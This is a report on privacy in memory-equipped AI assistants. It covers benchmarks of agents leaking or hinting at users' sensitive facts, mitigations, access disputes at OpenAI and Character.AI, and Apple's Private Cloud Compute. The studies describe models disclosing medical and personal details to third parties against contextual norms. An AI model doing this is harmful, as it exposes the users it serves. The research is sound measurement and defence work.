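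The percentages overstate how often agents leak in ordinary work. Guo and colleagues worded the tasks to encourage over-sharing, though never to request it, and kept only tasks in which another agent had already leaked. Comparing types of information is probably more useful. Agents leaked personal preferences 84.7% of the time and booking details 76.5%, but credit card details only 17.1%, and they handled medical information relatively well. They seem to be better at protecting information that looks secret. If so, they would protect Joan's diagnosis better than her booking at an epilepsy clinic.

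### Hints, and facts that are harmless apart

The automated judge in CIMemories counted an attribute as revealed only if the message stated its whole value, but a recipient can learn a great deal from less than that. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that books a hotel for a user with diabetes. The message never mentions diabetes, but it requests a low-sugar breakfast and a refrigerator for medical supplies, so the work contact who arranges the trip can guess that the user has the condition.

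In one test, researchers gave models the memories of invented people, added records pointing to one sensitive fact, and had the models answer routine requests about travel, meals and meetings. A separate model then read each reply and made up to three guesses about the sender. To account for lucky guesses, the researchers subtracted the rate of correct guesses for the same people without the sensitive records. When told not to overshare, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash never named the sensitive fact, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 named it in 0.9% of cases. The guessing model still identified it in 25.2%, 16.3% and 16.2% of cases respectively, counting a case if any of five replies revealed it. The tasks did not require these hints; for example, an assistant could ask whether a room has a refrigerator without saying what it is for.

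People can also infer a fact by combining statements that don't reveal it separately. Nissenbaum retells a story from the legal scholar Ruth Gavison in which a priest remarks at a party that the first person to confess to him had committed a murder. Another guest mentions being the first person to confess to the priest. Anyone who hears both remarks can tell that this guest committed a murder.

An assistant with long-term memory can combine facts from separate conversations into a secret the user never stated. For example, a user mentions the date of an appointment in one conversation and the code used to book it in another, and in a third the assistant reads a public directory that lists the code as a counselling programme. In *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) built 288 cases of this kind and tested six memory systems with the same small Qwen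 model. The later task never required the secret. In 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, depending on the memory system, the model still stated the whole secret and linked it to the right person in at least two of three attempts. With the full conversations in the prompt, the figure was 22.9%.

Some of the memory systems had lost part of the information, so a low rate in this test does not necessarily mean discretion. The links between records mattered as much as the facts in them. When the researchers replaced the names and reference numbers that tied records to one person, the rate for one memory system fell from 15.0% to 1.9%, although every sensitive value was still in the prompt. A filter that checks each memory when the service saves it would miss these cases, because nobody can tell then what a later record will reveal about an earlier one.

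KC, Neekhra and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Disclosure*, call the result a compositional privacy harm. They define this as a chain of steps, each lawful and each necessary for the harm, that carries information into a setting where its use breaks the norms of the original one. Their example is a cancer survivor with a legal right not to declare the illness to an insurer. The survivor tells a chatbot about the cancer and later asks it to help with an insurance form. The chatbot's draft never mentions cancer, but it includes regular hospital follow-ups and a "health-related" career break. The insurer's software then raises the risk rating. An auditor who examined only the chatbot's memory store, or only the insurer's software, would find nothing wrong. Lawyers may dispute whether every step is lawful, but the example doesn't depend on a data breach or on anyone meaning harm.

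### Instructions, filters and training

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to be careful. In CIMemories, stricter prompts made GPT-5 reveal less of everything, including the facts that the recipient needed. Recent models did better in InferPriv, where the added instruction cut GPT-6.1 Sol's explicit disclosures from 10.3% of cases to none and barely affected its task performance. Hints were harder to suppress, and giving the model more time to reason did not remove them.

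Another approach is to keep unneeded facts out of the prompt. *HEAMS* (2026) compared memory systems on 729 tasks. With everything in the prompt, 50.8% of the details that should have stayed private leaked. One memory system reduced this to 35.3%, and to 16.7% with a rule that it recall only what the task requires. With that rule, 70.1% of answers were helpful, down from 94.7% with the full prompt, but the share that were both helpful and free of leaks rose from 29.1% to 46.0%. With no memory, the leak rate was 1.2%, but only about a third of the answers were helpful.

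Output filters can work well against a narrow target. Yang and colleagues had a separate model check each answer against a description of what the task permitted and delete everything else. This reduced disclosure of the combined secret to zero for one memory system and 0.3% for another. A service using this method would have to write such a description for every task.

Training can also reduce inappropriate disclosure. *It Takes Two* (2026) tested SelfCI, a self-distillation method in which a model learns from its own outputs, on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. After 48 CIMemories tasks, the untrained model had revealed about 26% of attributes where they did not belong. CI-RL, an earlier reinforcement learning method, reduced this to about 21%, and SelfCI kept it below 5%. That is a large gain, but it comes from one small model on one benchmark. According to *Mitigating Over-Personalization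 in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026), results on that benchmark are hard to reproduce because much of the public CIMemories data lacks its labels. Yang and colleagues tested a model that other researchers had trained for contextual integrity. It disclosed fewer of the combined secrets than the original model, but still disclosed some, and it completed fewer of the ordinary tasks.

Later training can undo such gains. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that harmless fine-tuning, such as training a model to be more helpful, can weaken the model's ability to tell which memories a task needs. A model trained this way might mention an inheritance dispute in a visa application. This can happen unintentionally, and an operator that intended it could presumably weaken the ability further.

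### Whose instructions rank higher

Developers publish documents describing how their models should treat the parties who instruct them. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, from January 2026, ranks Anthropic first, then operators (the businesses that build products on Claude), then users, though not rigidly. OpenAI's Model Spec similarly places OpenAI's own rules above developers' instructions, and developers' instructions above users'.

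A business can therefore narrow what the model does, for example to answering questions about appointments. But Anthropic's document sets some limits that no business can lift. Claude should always tell users what it cannot help with, so that they can look elsewhere. It should not deceive them in ways that damage their interests, and it should refuse to take part in clearly illegal acts against them, including unauthorized data collection and privacy violations. For example, if a clinic using Claude as a scheduling assistant told it to coax diagnoses out of patients and pass them unlawfully to an advertiser, Claude should refuse.

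These limits support a custodial promise less than they might seem to. They concern illegal collection, and an operator that reads chats under terms its users have accepted will usually say it is acting lawfully. They also apply only to what the model does, and a business can copy a customer's message before the model receives it. The companies at the top of each ranking write and revise the documents and train the models to follow them. The specifications also describe intended behavior, and the leak rates above suggest how far a model can depart from an instruction it has clearly been given.

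### A clean record does not show inability

Suppose that a future model does much better, and a tester finds no leaks at all in 3,000 independent trials. By the formula for missed extractions, the highest leak rate p still compatible with this at 95% confidence is the one that would produce so clean a result 5% of the time:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

The model could still leak once in every thousand requests, so a service that handles a million such requests a day could pass the test and still have about a thousand leaks a day. Lowering that limit to one leak in a million requests would take about three million clean trials.

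The trials must also be independent, and repeated runs of the same task are not. Claude Opus 5 leaked in 32.5% of the AgentCIScope tasks on a single run and in 46% at least once over five runs. If every task had carried the same 32.5% risk on every run, the five-run figure would have been 86%, so the leaks were concentrated in particular tasks. Running 600 tasks five times each therefore reveals less about untried tasks than running 3,000 different tasks once.

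The larger problem is that the limit holds only for requests like those in the test, however many trials are run. GPT-6.1 Sol named the sensitive fact in 10.3% of its cases, and in none when its instructions included one sentence about oversharing. The operator can delete that sentence or ask in a form that no tester tried. Neither a perfect score nor a trained refusal prevents the operator from accessing the memory store directly.

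Defenders of behavioural tests can reply that the tests measure a danger that sealed hardware does not prevent. None of the leaks in this section required an administrator to look at a profile or an attacker to trick the model. A model inside an enclave could still mention Joan's seizures in an email to her employer. That email might well harm her more than a curious engineer would, so sealing a service makes such tests more important.

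An operator that cannot read its users' conversations also cannot count the leaks in them, so it has to test for leaks beforehand, using profiles of invented people like those in CIMemories.

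## Access policies under test: reviewers, courts, a bankruptcy and a research dispute

Most AI services protect stored conversations with rules about who may read them. Four disputes in 2025 and 2026 tested such rules. In each, private information reached, or may have reached, someone users probably did not have in mind when they typed it. This can happen because staff break the rule, because the rule allows more than users supposed, or because someone with power over the operator, such as a judge, overrides it. Closer supervision of staff helps only in the first case.

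### The people who read ChatGPT conversations

OpenAI hires hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies, as Cox (2026) reported in *Inside 'Project Lily'*. Cox, who writes for the news site 404 Media, had seen leaked internal documents and some of the prompts. The contractors can read whole conversations, and their ratings help make ChatGPT less sycophantic and less likely to talk as though it were a person. Under their guidelines, ChatGPT can write "I found some information" but not "as a chef, I like to...", according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026). The project is meant to improve the product and runs separately from the safety teams that look for threats of harm, so OpenAI can't justify this reading on the ground that someone's life may be in danger.

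The contractors do not see usernames. However, *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they can see a summary of the user's memories above the prompt, which sometimes shows what the person has used ChatGPT for before and where they may live. A plausible reason for showing the summary is that ChatGPT draws on memories when it answers, and a reviewer who can't see them can't judge whether the reply used them sensibly. But a contractor who opens Joan's question about a recipe might learn that the person asking has epilepsy.

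### What the privacy filter removes

According to Constantin, OpenAI says that a model called Privacy Filter removes personal information from chats before contractors see them. OpenAI has released a version of the model publicly and uses a fine-tuned version internally. The public version looks for eight kinds of text: names of private people, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. It replaces each with a label that gives only its type.

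On a standard benchmark whose answer key OpenAI had corrected, the filter found 98.08% of the personal details, missing about two in every hundred. If misses were independent, a conversation with 20 such details would have about a one-in-three chance of reaching a reviewer with at least one intact. The miss rate on real chats could be higher or lower. On one specialized set of texts, the filter scored 54% on a combined measure of misses and false alarms, and reached 96% only after further training. OpenAI warns that the filter can miss uncommon identifiers and has more trouble with short texts, which give it little context.

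The filter's list of categories leaves a larger gap than its error rate does, because none of the eight covers a medical condition, a job or an employer. Suppose Joan writes that she runs the planetarium at a science museum and had a seizure on 3 March. A perfect filter would mask only the date, and anyone who knows the museum could work out who she is. OpenAI could add categories, but removing more would make the chat less useful to reviewers, who have to judge whether ChatGPT answered Joan's question about seizures.

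De-identification of this kind therefore makes it harder to tell who is speaking but leaves most of what they said. The memory summary weakens even the protection of identity, because it puts facts from separate conversations next to each other. Yang and colleagues found that the links between records mattered as much as the facts in them when a model pieced together a secret, and a human reader can use such links too. OpenAI describes Privacy Filter as "not an anonymization tool" and acknowledged to Cox that sensitive details can still get through.

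### What OpenAI had told users

On the published facts, OpenAI seems to have followed its own access rule, which lets contractors read chats for purposes that include improving models. A June 2026 copy of OpenAI's *Data usage for consumer services FAQ*, from three months before Cox's report, already contained the rule. It allows access by a "limited number" of people but gives no figure, and hundreds of readers is a limited number for a service with more than 900 million users.

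If OpenAI broke its policy, it most likely did so by showing reviewers the memory summaries. OpenAI tells users that it shares with service providers only the minimum content they need for the purpose. A critic could argue that someone grading an answer about a recipe doesn't need to know what else the person uses ChatGPT for. OpenAI could reply that the reviewer needs to see whatever the model saw. The word "minimum" doesn't settle this, and OpenAI decides how to interpret it.

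OpenAI did less to make the practice known. According to Constantin, the company did not answer when 404 Media asked where it tells users that people may read their chats, and it pointed to a help page only after the story appeared. The March 2026 version of another page, on how OpenAI uses people's data to improve its models, described training but did not mention human readers. One person who works with the prompts told Cox that users would not imagine "some contractor somewhere" analyzing their conversations. Tech Times UK noted that many users ask the chatbot to keep a secret.

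Joan could have kept a conversation out of the project by using a temporary chat, or by opting out of model improvement before starting the conversation. Once OpenAI has de-identified a copy, she can't withdraw it by opting out or deleting the chat.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic uses human review to improve its models, as it confirmed to 404 Media. According to Constantin, it does this for users who turn the setting on, and it removes account identifiers first. Constantin adds that Google's Gemini displays a notice that people review some saved chats.

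Two ChatGPT users have since filed a proposed class action, reported in Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. They allege that OpenAI misled them about how private their conversations were, and that outside companies review millions of chats without users' consent. Even if staff followed an access rule exactly, that would be no defence against the allegation that OpenAI misled users. European law separately requires the company that collects the data to inform people.

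### A court order to keep deleted chats

The *New York Times* sued OpenAI in late 2023, alleging that the company had trained its models on the newspaper's work without proper compensation. The case later became part of a group of 16 copyright lawsuits, as the National Law Review (2026) recounts. The *Times* and other plaintiffs wanted to see users' conversations. By OpenAI's account, they hoped to find people using ChatGPT to get around the newspaper's paywall. Two federal judges in New York made the main decisions:

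| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | Magistrate Judge Ona Wang orders OpenAI to keep chat logs that it would otherwise delete |
| 9 October 2025 | Wang approves an agreement that ends this duty for logs from 26 September onward |
| 7 November 2025 | Wang orders OpenAI to hand over 20 million de-identified conversations |
| 2 December 2025 | Wang refuses to reconsider |
| 5 January 2026 | District Judge Sidney Stein upholds Wang's orders |
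| 9 March 2026 | Wang orders OpenAI to hand over 88 million output logs from before it added a filter against reproducing protected text |

The May order stopped OpenAI from keeping one of its central promises to users, to erase deleted chats within 30 days. It required the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", as quoted in the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). If Joan deleted a chat about her epilepsy in June 2025, it disappeared from her history, but OpenAI had to keep a copy. OpenAI objected that the order was an "overreach" that put its users' privacy at risk, according to Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data*.

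The order lasted about four months, but under the October agreement OpenAI had to go on preserving the data it already held, unless it came from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK, as MLex reported in *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025). Later that month, in an update to *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the newspaper was still demanding a set of user data from April to September 2025. Joan lives in the United States, so that set could have included her deleted chat.

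### The 20 million conversations

The second dispute concerned chats that users had not necessarily deleted. The news organizations first asked for a sample of 120 million chats, then accepted OpenAI's counteroffer of 20 million, according to The AI Report's *Federal Judge Orders OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*. The sample was a random selection of chats from December 2022 to November 2024. It excluded business, education and API customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025).

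OpenAI then resisted handing over the whole sample, arguing that most of the chats were irrelevant to the case and that disclosing them would invade its users' privacy. It offered to search the sample and hand over only the chats that involved the plaintiffs' work. Wang rejected this, reasoning that no case law obliges a court to order the least burdensome form of disclosure. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports that Wang added in December that OpenAI had not shown how its users' privacy was at risk, since it would de-identify the chats and a protective order restricted what the plaintiffs could do with them.

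Stein agreed in January, writing that Wang had "adequately balanced ChatGPT users' privacy interests" against the relevance of the documents (quoted in MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets*, 2026). OpenAI had relied on an earlier case in which privacy counted for more. Stein held that this case was different because nobody disputed that OpenAI legally owned the logs, and because users had submitted their messages voluntarily. On this view, Joan's decision to tell ChatGPT about her condition weakens the argument for keeping the record of it from others. OpenAI acknowledges in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that it complied.

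The court overrode OpenAI's access policy, though the company defended it. OpenAI's staff did not break the policy. It mentions handling legal matters, so a careful reader could have predicted some disclosure. But few readers would expect that phrase to cover giving a newspaper's lawyers 20 million conversations in a case to which the users were not parties.

OpenAI argued in court that giving de-identified chats to people bound by a protective order would invade its users' privacy, yet in Project Lily it gave de-identified chats to contractors bound by confidentiality terms and treated that as adequate protection. The situations differ, since the plaintiffs are OpenAI's opponents and its contractors work under its instructions. But if a chat with the names removed can still harm its author when a lawyer reads it, it can presumably do the same when a contractor reads it.

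The plaintiffs could request these conversations only because OpenAI had them in a form it could read. *When Chats Become Evidence* (Data Privacy and Security Insider, 2026) reports that the company routinely holds tens of billions of such logs. Shorter retention would have left fewer old chats to request, but a court can suspend deletion, as the May order showed. This is presumably why OpenAI responded to the lawsuit with a plan for encryption that would prevent even the company from reading the chats.

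### A bankrupt company's chats

An operator can also stop being the operator without changing its policy. Character.AI, an AI companion service once worth more than $1 billion, had faced lawsuits over the deaths of users who were minors. It announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026).

A company in bankruptcy sells its assets to pay its creditors, and Character.AI's assets included its users' conversations. People tell an AI companion things they would not type into a search engine, and these users had chosen to tell them to Character.AI in particular. Forty-two attorneys general objected to a sale of the chats, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026).

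In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval. Under the terms Character.AI set out in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the service will keep running and user data will move with it, except for the accounts and data of users under 18.

If the court approves the sale, a different company will hold everything an adult user has written, though the user may notice no change in the app. This closely fits Nissenbaum's point that a company can obtain data by buying the firm that holds it. Nobody has to break a rule to open a chat, because the people the rule authorizes will now work for the buyer, which can also revise the rule.

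Whether this breaks Character.AI's policy depends on what the company had told users about a sale. Privacy policies commonly reserve the right to transfer data along with the business, and a sale under such a clause complies with the policy. Under US bankruptcy law, a company that promised not to transfer identifiable data can sell it only if a court approves the sale after a privacy ombudsman is appointed. The ombudsman is an independent person who advises the judge on how the sale would affect customers.

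The exclusion of minors shows that the terms of a sale can protect some users, though adults received less protection. The attorneys general may have helped bring about the exclusion, but the company's announcement does not establish that. If chats had been encrypted with keys held only on users' devices, the buyer could not have read old chats from either group. It could still have changed the app to collect readable chats from then on.

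### The mathematicians' question

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe how fluids move. The model proved that a smooth flow can reach unlimited speed in finite time. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, had been working on closely related questions. Buckmaster publicly asked whether OpenAI had taken its direction from their work, and whether private material from Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, could have played a part (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*).

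The two had been putting unpublished drafts into Codex, according to *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026). Buckmaster had asked OpenAI whether it trained on those sessions and at first received no answer. But Buckmaster also said there was no evidence OpenAI had used their data.

OpenAI replied that it had not accessed the pair's specific user data while pursuing the proof. It thought it unlikely, but could not "rule out that de-identified data derived from their usage of our products" had helped to improve its models. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that now that OpenAI could see the other approach, the two appeared to be different. He also said that OpenAI had begun the effort after hearing rumors that Anthropic's models had solved a major problem. That is a plausible innocent explanation for the timing, because a rumor that a problem has been solved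 is a strong reason to work on it, and OpenAI could have acted on the rumor without anyone reading a chat.

A second mathematician, Andreas Thom, had raised a similar question. One of ten results that OpenAI announced in August concerned non-sofic groups, his specialty, and OpenAI acknowledged that the result drew heavily on earlier work by Thom and Gábor Kun. Thom and colleagues had discussed the subject with ChatGPT before the announcement. He was struck by how well OpenAI knew methods that were neither the most obvious nor the most promising route to the result, according to InternetUA's *Математик Андреас Том просить OpenAI довести, що вона не використала його роботу* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a report in The Verge. The model could have learned those methods from published papers. Thom wrote to two OpenAI researchers to ask whether the chats had been in the training data or available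 to the model as it worked. By his account, they addressed only direct access to the chats.

An access policy covers whether anyone opened a user's chats, not whether those chats influenced the model. A company can keep every employee out of a user's sessions while an automated process removes the names and adds the sessions to a training set. OpenAI's consumer rules allow this unless the user has opted out. OpenAI excludes business accounts by default.

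### Records that could have settled it

It was never established whether text from these mathematicians' sessions entered the training data, or whether it made any difference if it did. Several records could have answered parts of the question:

- Access logs for the accounts involved. An outside examiner could check OpenAI's denial against them, provided they also cover access by automated agents.
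- The type of each account and the history of its training setting. If the drafts went through a business account, or a personal one whose owner had opted out, OpenAI's rules would have kept them out of training. The mathematicians could supply some of this themselves.
- A dated inventory of the training data for every version of the model. One would not be enough, because OpenAI brought in newer versions of the model, which was still in training, while the work was going on.
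- The agents' own messages. OpenAI's agents exchanged about 2.7 million of them on Navier–Stokes, so someone could trace where the main idea of the proof first appeared and what came before it.

The inventory matters most, and de-identification makes it harder to use. Once OpenAI has separated a chat from its author's account, it may have no record linking Buckmaster's name to Buckmaster's text. De-identification protects users from a curious reader, but it also removes their means of proving what happened to their text. This may be why OpenAI could firmly deny direct access but could not rule out an indirect contribution.

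Even with the names missing, the mathematicians could give their drafts to an examiner whom both sides trust, who could search the training data for matching passages. A long match would be good evidence that the text was there. Finding no match would be weaker evidence that it was absent, since processing may have changed the wording. Membership inference is too unreliable to replace such a search. Even a match would not show that the drafts helped to produce the proof. To show that, OpenAI would have to retrain the model without them and compare the results, which would be extremely expensive.

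Thom made the more basic objection that de-identification can remove a name but not the content of a mathematical idea. The method relies on data being harmless once nobody can tell whose it is. That is at least partly true of a diagnosis, since Joan has much less to fear from a record of an epileptic seizure if it really can't be traced to her. But an unpublished proof is valuable to a competitor with or without a name on it, so removing the name does little to protect its author.

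On the available evidence, OpenAI did not break its access policy in this dispute. If it trained on the sessions under settings that allowed it, the policy as written permitted what the mathematicians feared.

### What rules can do

Despite these cases, policy is still a reasonable safeguard in general, and it is cheap. An operator can write contracts, restrict permissions and log access on the machines it already has, and apply the rules immediately to every chat it has stored. Sealed hardware requires new machines and carefully redesigned software, and it doesn't protect old chats that remain in an ordinary database.

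Access rules also let staff view user data for good reasons, such as tracing an attacker, helping a customer whose account has gone wrong, or finding out why a model gave dangerous advice. Even Project Lily had a purpose that many users would support, since its contractors were trying to reduce sycophancy. Several lawsuits claim that an overly sycophantic ChatGPT model contributed to suicides. OpenAI might find some of these faults with invented conversations, but it is hard to imitate how a desperate person writes.

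Courts and regulators can also enforce rules. Users can sue a company over a promise it has published, as the two ChatGPT users have done. The attorneys general could object to Character.AI's sale before it was complete, and they could consider whether its terms were fair to children, which no chip can decide. In the *Times* case, the protective order that limits what the plaintiffs may do with 20 million conversations is an access policy that a judge can enforce. Italy's data protection regulator has fined OpenAI €15 million, €9 million of it for processing data without an adequate legal basis, as Constantin notes.

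But enforcement depends on somebody discovering a violation. The public learned the details of Project Lily from leaked documents. The company the mathematicians suspected held the records that could confirm or dispel their suspicion.

The public evidence from the four episodes doesn't show any employee breaking an access rule. That is mildly reassuring, but the episodes are a poor sample for judging how often employees break such rules. They came to light through a leak, a lawsuit, a bankruptcy and a dispute over credit, none of which would reveal an engineer who quietly looked up a former partner's chats. The episodes do support the narrower point that a user's information can go to contractors, opposing lawyers or a new owner, and perhaps into a competitor's model, while every employee follows the rules. A policy may be good enough for someone who worries about idle curiosity among staff,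 but it can't support a promise that the operator is unable to see a profile, because the operator could in all four cases.

Operators could make their policies easier to check without sealing anything. They could ask users for permission before letting people read their chats, instead of relying on an opt-out. They could publish how many conversations reviewers open and for which permitted reasons, and let an outside auditor compare those figures with the access logs. They could also record which of each user's chats entered a training set, before de-identification removes the link between chat and user, and give the user that record. An auditor would still have to trust that the logs are complete, since the operator runs the machines that write them.

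## Apple's Private Cloud Compute: software that outsiders can identify and inspect

Apple designed Private Cloud Compute (PCC) so that users would not have to trust its staff or its internal records. When a request from an iPhone, iPad or Mac is too complex for the model on the device, the device sends it to PCC, a fleet of servers that Apple announced in June 2024. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, nobody except the user can access the data sent there, not even Apple. PCC is probably the most fully documented attempt to make an operator unable to see its users' data.

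PCC has an easier task than ChatGPT in one respect, because it isn't supposed to hold a profile. Joan's device sends the data needed for a particular request, and the server is meant to delete that data after answering. This promise covers only the server's copy. If Joan asks for a summary of an email, the original stays with her mail provider, under that provider's rules.

### The five requirements

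Apple set itself these requirements:

- Stateless computation. The server may use Joan's data only to answer her request. It must keep nothing afterwards, even for logging or debugging.
- Enforceable guarantees. Technical limits must secure the promise. It must not depend on outside equipment such as load balancers, which distribute traffic among servers and might record it while engineers are tracing a fault.
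- No privileged runtime access. Apple's engineers must have no special way in, even during a serious outage, and no way to load extra software onto a running server.
- Non-targetability. Nobody should be able to go after one user's data without attacking the whole system, which would be harder to hide.
- Verifiable transparency. Researchers must be able to inspect the software and confirm that the same software is answering users.

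Apple's servers leave out the remote command line that engineers normally use to fix an outage, along with the debugging tools and the general-purpose logging system. Only predefined log entries and metrics that Apple has reviewed can leave a server. Each server also encrypts its disk with random keys that it discards at every restart, so anything a program wrote there becomes unreadable.

All of this would be Apple describing its own machines if outsiders couldn't check it, so most of the weight falls on verifiable transparency.

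### One request, step by step

Suppose Joan's neurologist sends her a long email about changing her medicine, and she taps "Summarize" on her iPhone. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues reverse-engineered the software on Apple's devices and reported in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2026) that requests for summaries went to PCC while proofreading stayed on the device. The software chooses between the two without telling the user, and the team found no setting that would keep everything local.

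1. The phone gets permission. It shows an Apple identity service that it is entitled to use PCC and receives a long-lived token, which it later exchanges for a batch of one-time tokens. Apple signs these "blind", without seeing their final form, so it can recognize a valid token later but can't tell whose it is. This keeps out people who have no right to use the service. It does not completely hide which requests belong together, because each one-time token comes with a value that ties it to the long-lived one. Apple limits the risk by giving all the necessary pieces only to the server that handles the request.

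2. The phone obtains attestations. A load balancer offers a small set of servers, and each server's attestation contains its measurement and a public key for encrypting data to it. Apple certifies each server's keys after inspecting the machine in the data center, with an outside observer monitoring the process. The phone would reject a fake server, or a real one running altered software. It would not notice a forgery by someone who had extracted a genuine server's signing key.

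3. The phone looks up the measurement in the transparency log. If Apple wrote a special version of the software to record Joan's emails, her phone would refuse to use it unless Apple had entered it in the public log. If Apple did enter it, the phone would accept it like any other release.

4. The phone encrypts the request. Only the chosen servers can recover the key, so the load balancer and anyone watching the network see unreadable data. Encryption doesn't restrict the program at the other end, which has to decrypt the email to summarize it.

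5. A relay passes the request on. Another company runs the relay, which sees Joan's internet address but can't read her request. Apple's equipment receives the request without the address, and so can't easily steer Joan towards a server that someone has tampered with. If Apple and the relay company secretly compared records, Joan's phone would have no means of detecting it. The relay also can't do anything about an email that begins "Dear Joan".

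6. The server answers and deletes the request. Joan can see that a summary has arrived, but her phone receives no evidence of the deletion. As Dittmar and colleagues point out, a cryptographic protocol alone can't force a server to forget. Software has to do the deleting.

Dittmar and colleagues made more than 40,000 requests to PCC and found that its answers did not depend on earlier requests. That result is consistent with servers that keep nothing, but servers that archived every request and never read the archive would have given the same answers.

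### What the log can catch

A software transparency log computes a fingerprint for each entry, then a fingerprint for each pair of fingerprints, and so on until a single value represents the entire log. Changing an old entry changes that final value. To confirm that one release is in a log of 1,000, a device needs only about ten intermediate fingerprints, because ten rounds of pairing can cover 2¹⁰, or 1,024, entries.

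An operator could try to keep two logs, one for Joan's phone and one for everyone else. Each would look sound on its own, and people would discover the deception only by comparing the logs' final values. Apple's research tools include a consistency check for the log, which helps if enough people in different places run it.

Apple can also log a release before publishing the software itself. It undertakes to publish the software within 90 days of logging its measurement, or once relevant updates are available if that is sooner. Phones can use a release as soon as it is in the log, so Joan might send her neurologist's email to a program that no outsider could yet have read. If the program turned out to be harmful, outsiders could use the log to prove that Apple had approved it, but Joan would already have sent the email. The risk of being caught strongly deters a company with a reputation to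 lose, but it doesn't prevent the leak.

A more basic problem arises when the party to be kept out is Apple, because in the original design Apple makes the chip that signs the attestation, certifies that chip, runs the log and writes the phone software that checks everything. Apple could remove the check by updating the phone. Dittmar and colleagues found that the devices they examined do follow the published protocol. This is real, independent evidence, but it covers only the versions they examined.

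### What researchers can read, and what stays closed

Apple publishes the finished program files for every production release of PCC, including low-level firmware that it normally encrypts. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* (2024) introduced a Virtual Research Environment, which runs nearly the same software on an ordinary Mac. Researchers can use it to start a release, send requests to demonstration models, and modify the software. Apple has also published the source code for some important parts, such as the program that produces attestations and the one that filters outgoing logs.

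The rest of the source code is closed. According to Dittmar and colleagues, the program files also lack symbols, the names of functions and variables that help a reader understand machine code. Outsiders can't reproduce the builds, so they can't confirm that the published source code matches the running program. To be sure of their conclusions, they have to work from the machine code.

Apple could fairly reply that an examiner who reads the machine code is reading what actually runs, and so doesn't have to trust the source or the compiler. Reading machine code is slower than reading source code, but it is possible, and AI may be speeding it up. Waichulis (2026), writing in *Security Bite* about Apple's July 2026 updates for Macs, iPhones and iPads, was struck by how many of the reported flaws were credited to Claude, Codex and other AI tools and labs.

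Reading the source code can also mislead people about what the live service does. PCC's published code includes a check of the signature on the long-lived token, but Dittmar and colleagues found that the live service did not appear to perform it. They also got some "one-time" tokens to work between two and five times. These lapses mostly concern who may use PCC, and none let the team read anyone's requests. Apple responded by clarifying its documentation and left the protocol and the checks as they were. The service's behavior also depends on its settings, and the contents list of Apple's security guide, as archived by ConductAtlas, includes an appendix on services whose configuration can change while the server is running.

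Apple also commissions quarterly audits of how it sets up and protects the servers, but the auditor gives no opinion on Apple's AI services.

### Bounties and a flaw that an outsider found

Apple pays researchers who find ways to break PCC's guarantees. In October 2024 it announced these maximum awards:

| What the researcher demonstrates | Maximum award |
|---|---|
| A remote attack that runs any code with any permissions | $1,000,000 |
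| A remote attack that obtains a user's request data, or sensitive information about it, outside the protected servers | $250,000 |
| An attack from a privileged position on the network that obtains such data | $150,000 |
| An attack from such a position that runs code the attestation does not cover | $100,000 |
| Accidental disclosure through a mistake in deployment or configuration | $50,000 |

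Apple paid $150,000 to Drinor Selmanaj, the founder of the security company Sentry, for discovering a flaw in PCC, as Amir (2026) reported in *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability*. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes how the flaw allowed an attacker to write files with the highest privileges while a PCC server was starting up, and to redirect the server's operational data to a machine outside Apple's control. The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), states that an attacker in a privileged network position might have been able to leak sensitive information, and lists every release before 5E290.3 as affected.

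Selmanaj, an outsider, found this serious flaw by examining the software in Apple's research environment and was able to publish it, so the arrangement worked as Apple intended. An ordinary cloud service gives outsiders no comparable opportunity.

The case also shows that the phone's check would not have warned Joan about a flaw in Apple's own software, even with a correct attestation and a matching log entry. The people who run a data center's network are among those most likely to have a "privileged network position", so this is a realistic possibility when the operator is the party to be kept out.

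### Apple's newer models run partly on Google's machines

In June 2026 Apple announced a new generation of models built with technology from Google's Gemini family. Some run on the user's device, and PCC servers with Apple's own chips still handle many cloud requests. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes servers in Google Cloud, with Nvidia graphics processors and Intel processors, for the most demanding tasks, such as complex reasoning and using tools on the user's behalf. If Joan asks the assistant to compare her appointments with her medicine schedule and rearrange them, Google may own the machine that processes the request.

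Apple applies the same five requirements there. Its devices will trust only software that Apple has approved, and Apple promises to publish all the program files. It also keeps an append-only record of the Google hardware in the fleet. Besides using commercial enclave technology in the servers, Apple extends its inspection and access rules to everything from the firmware to the application.

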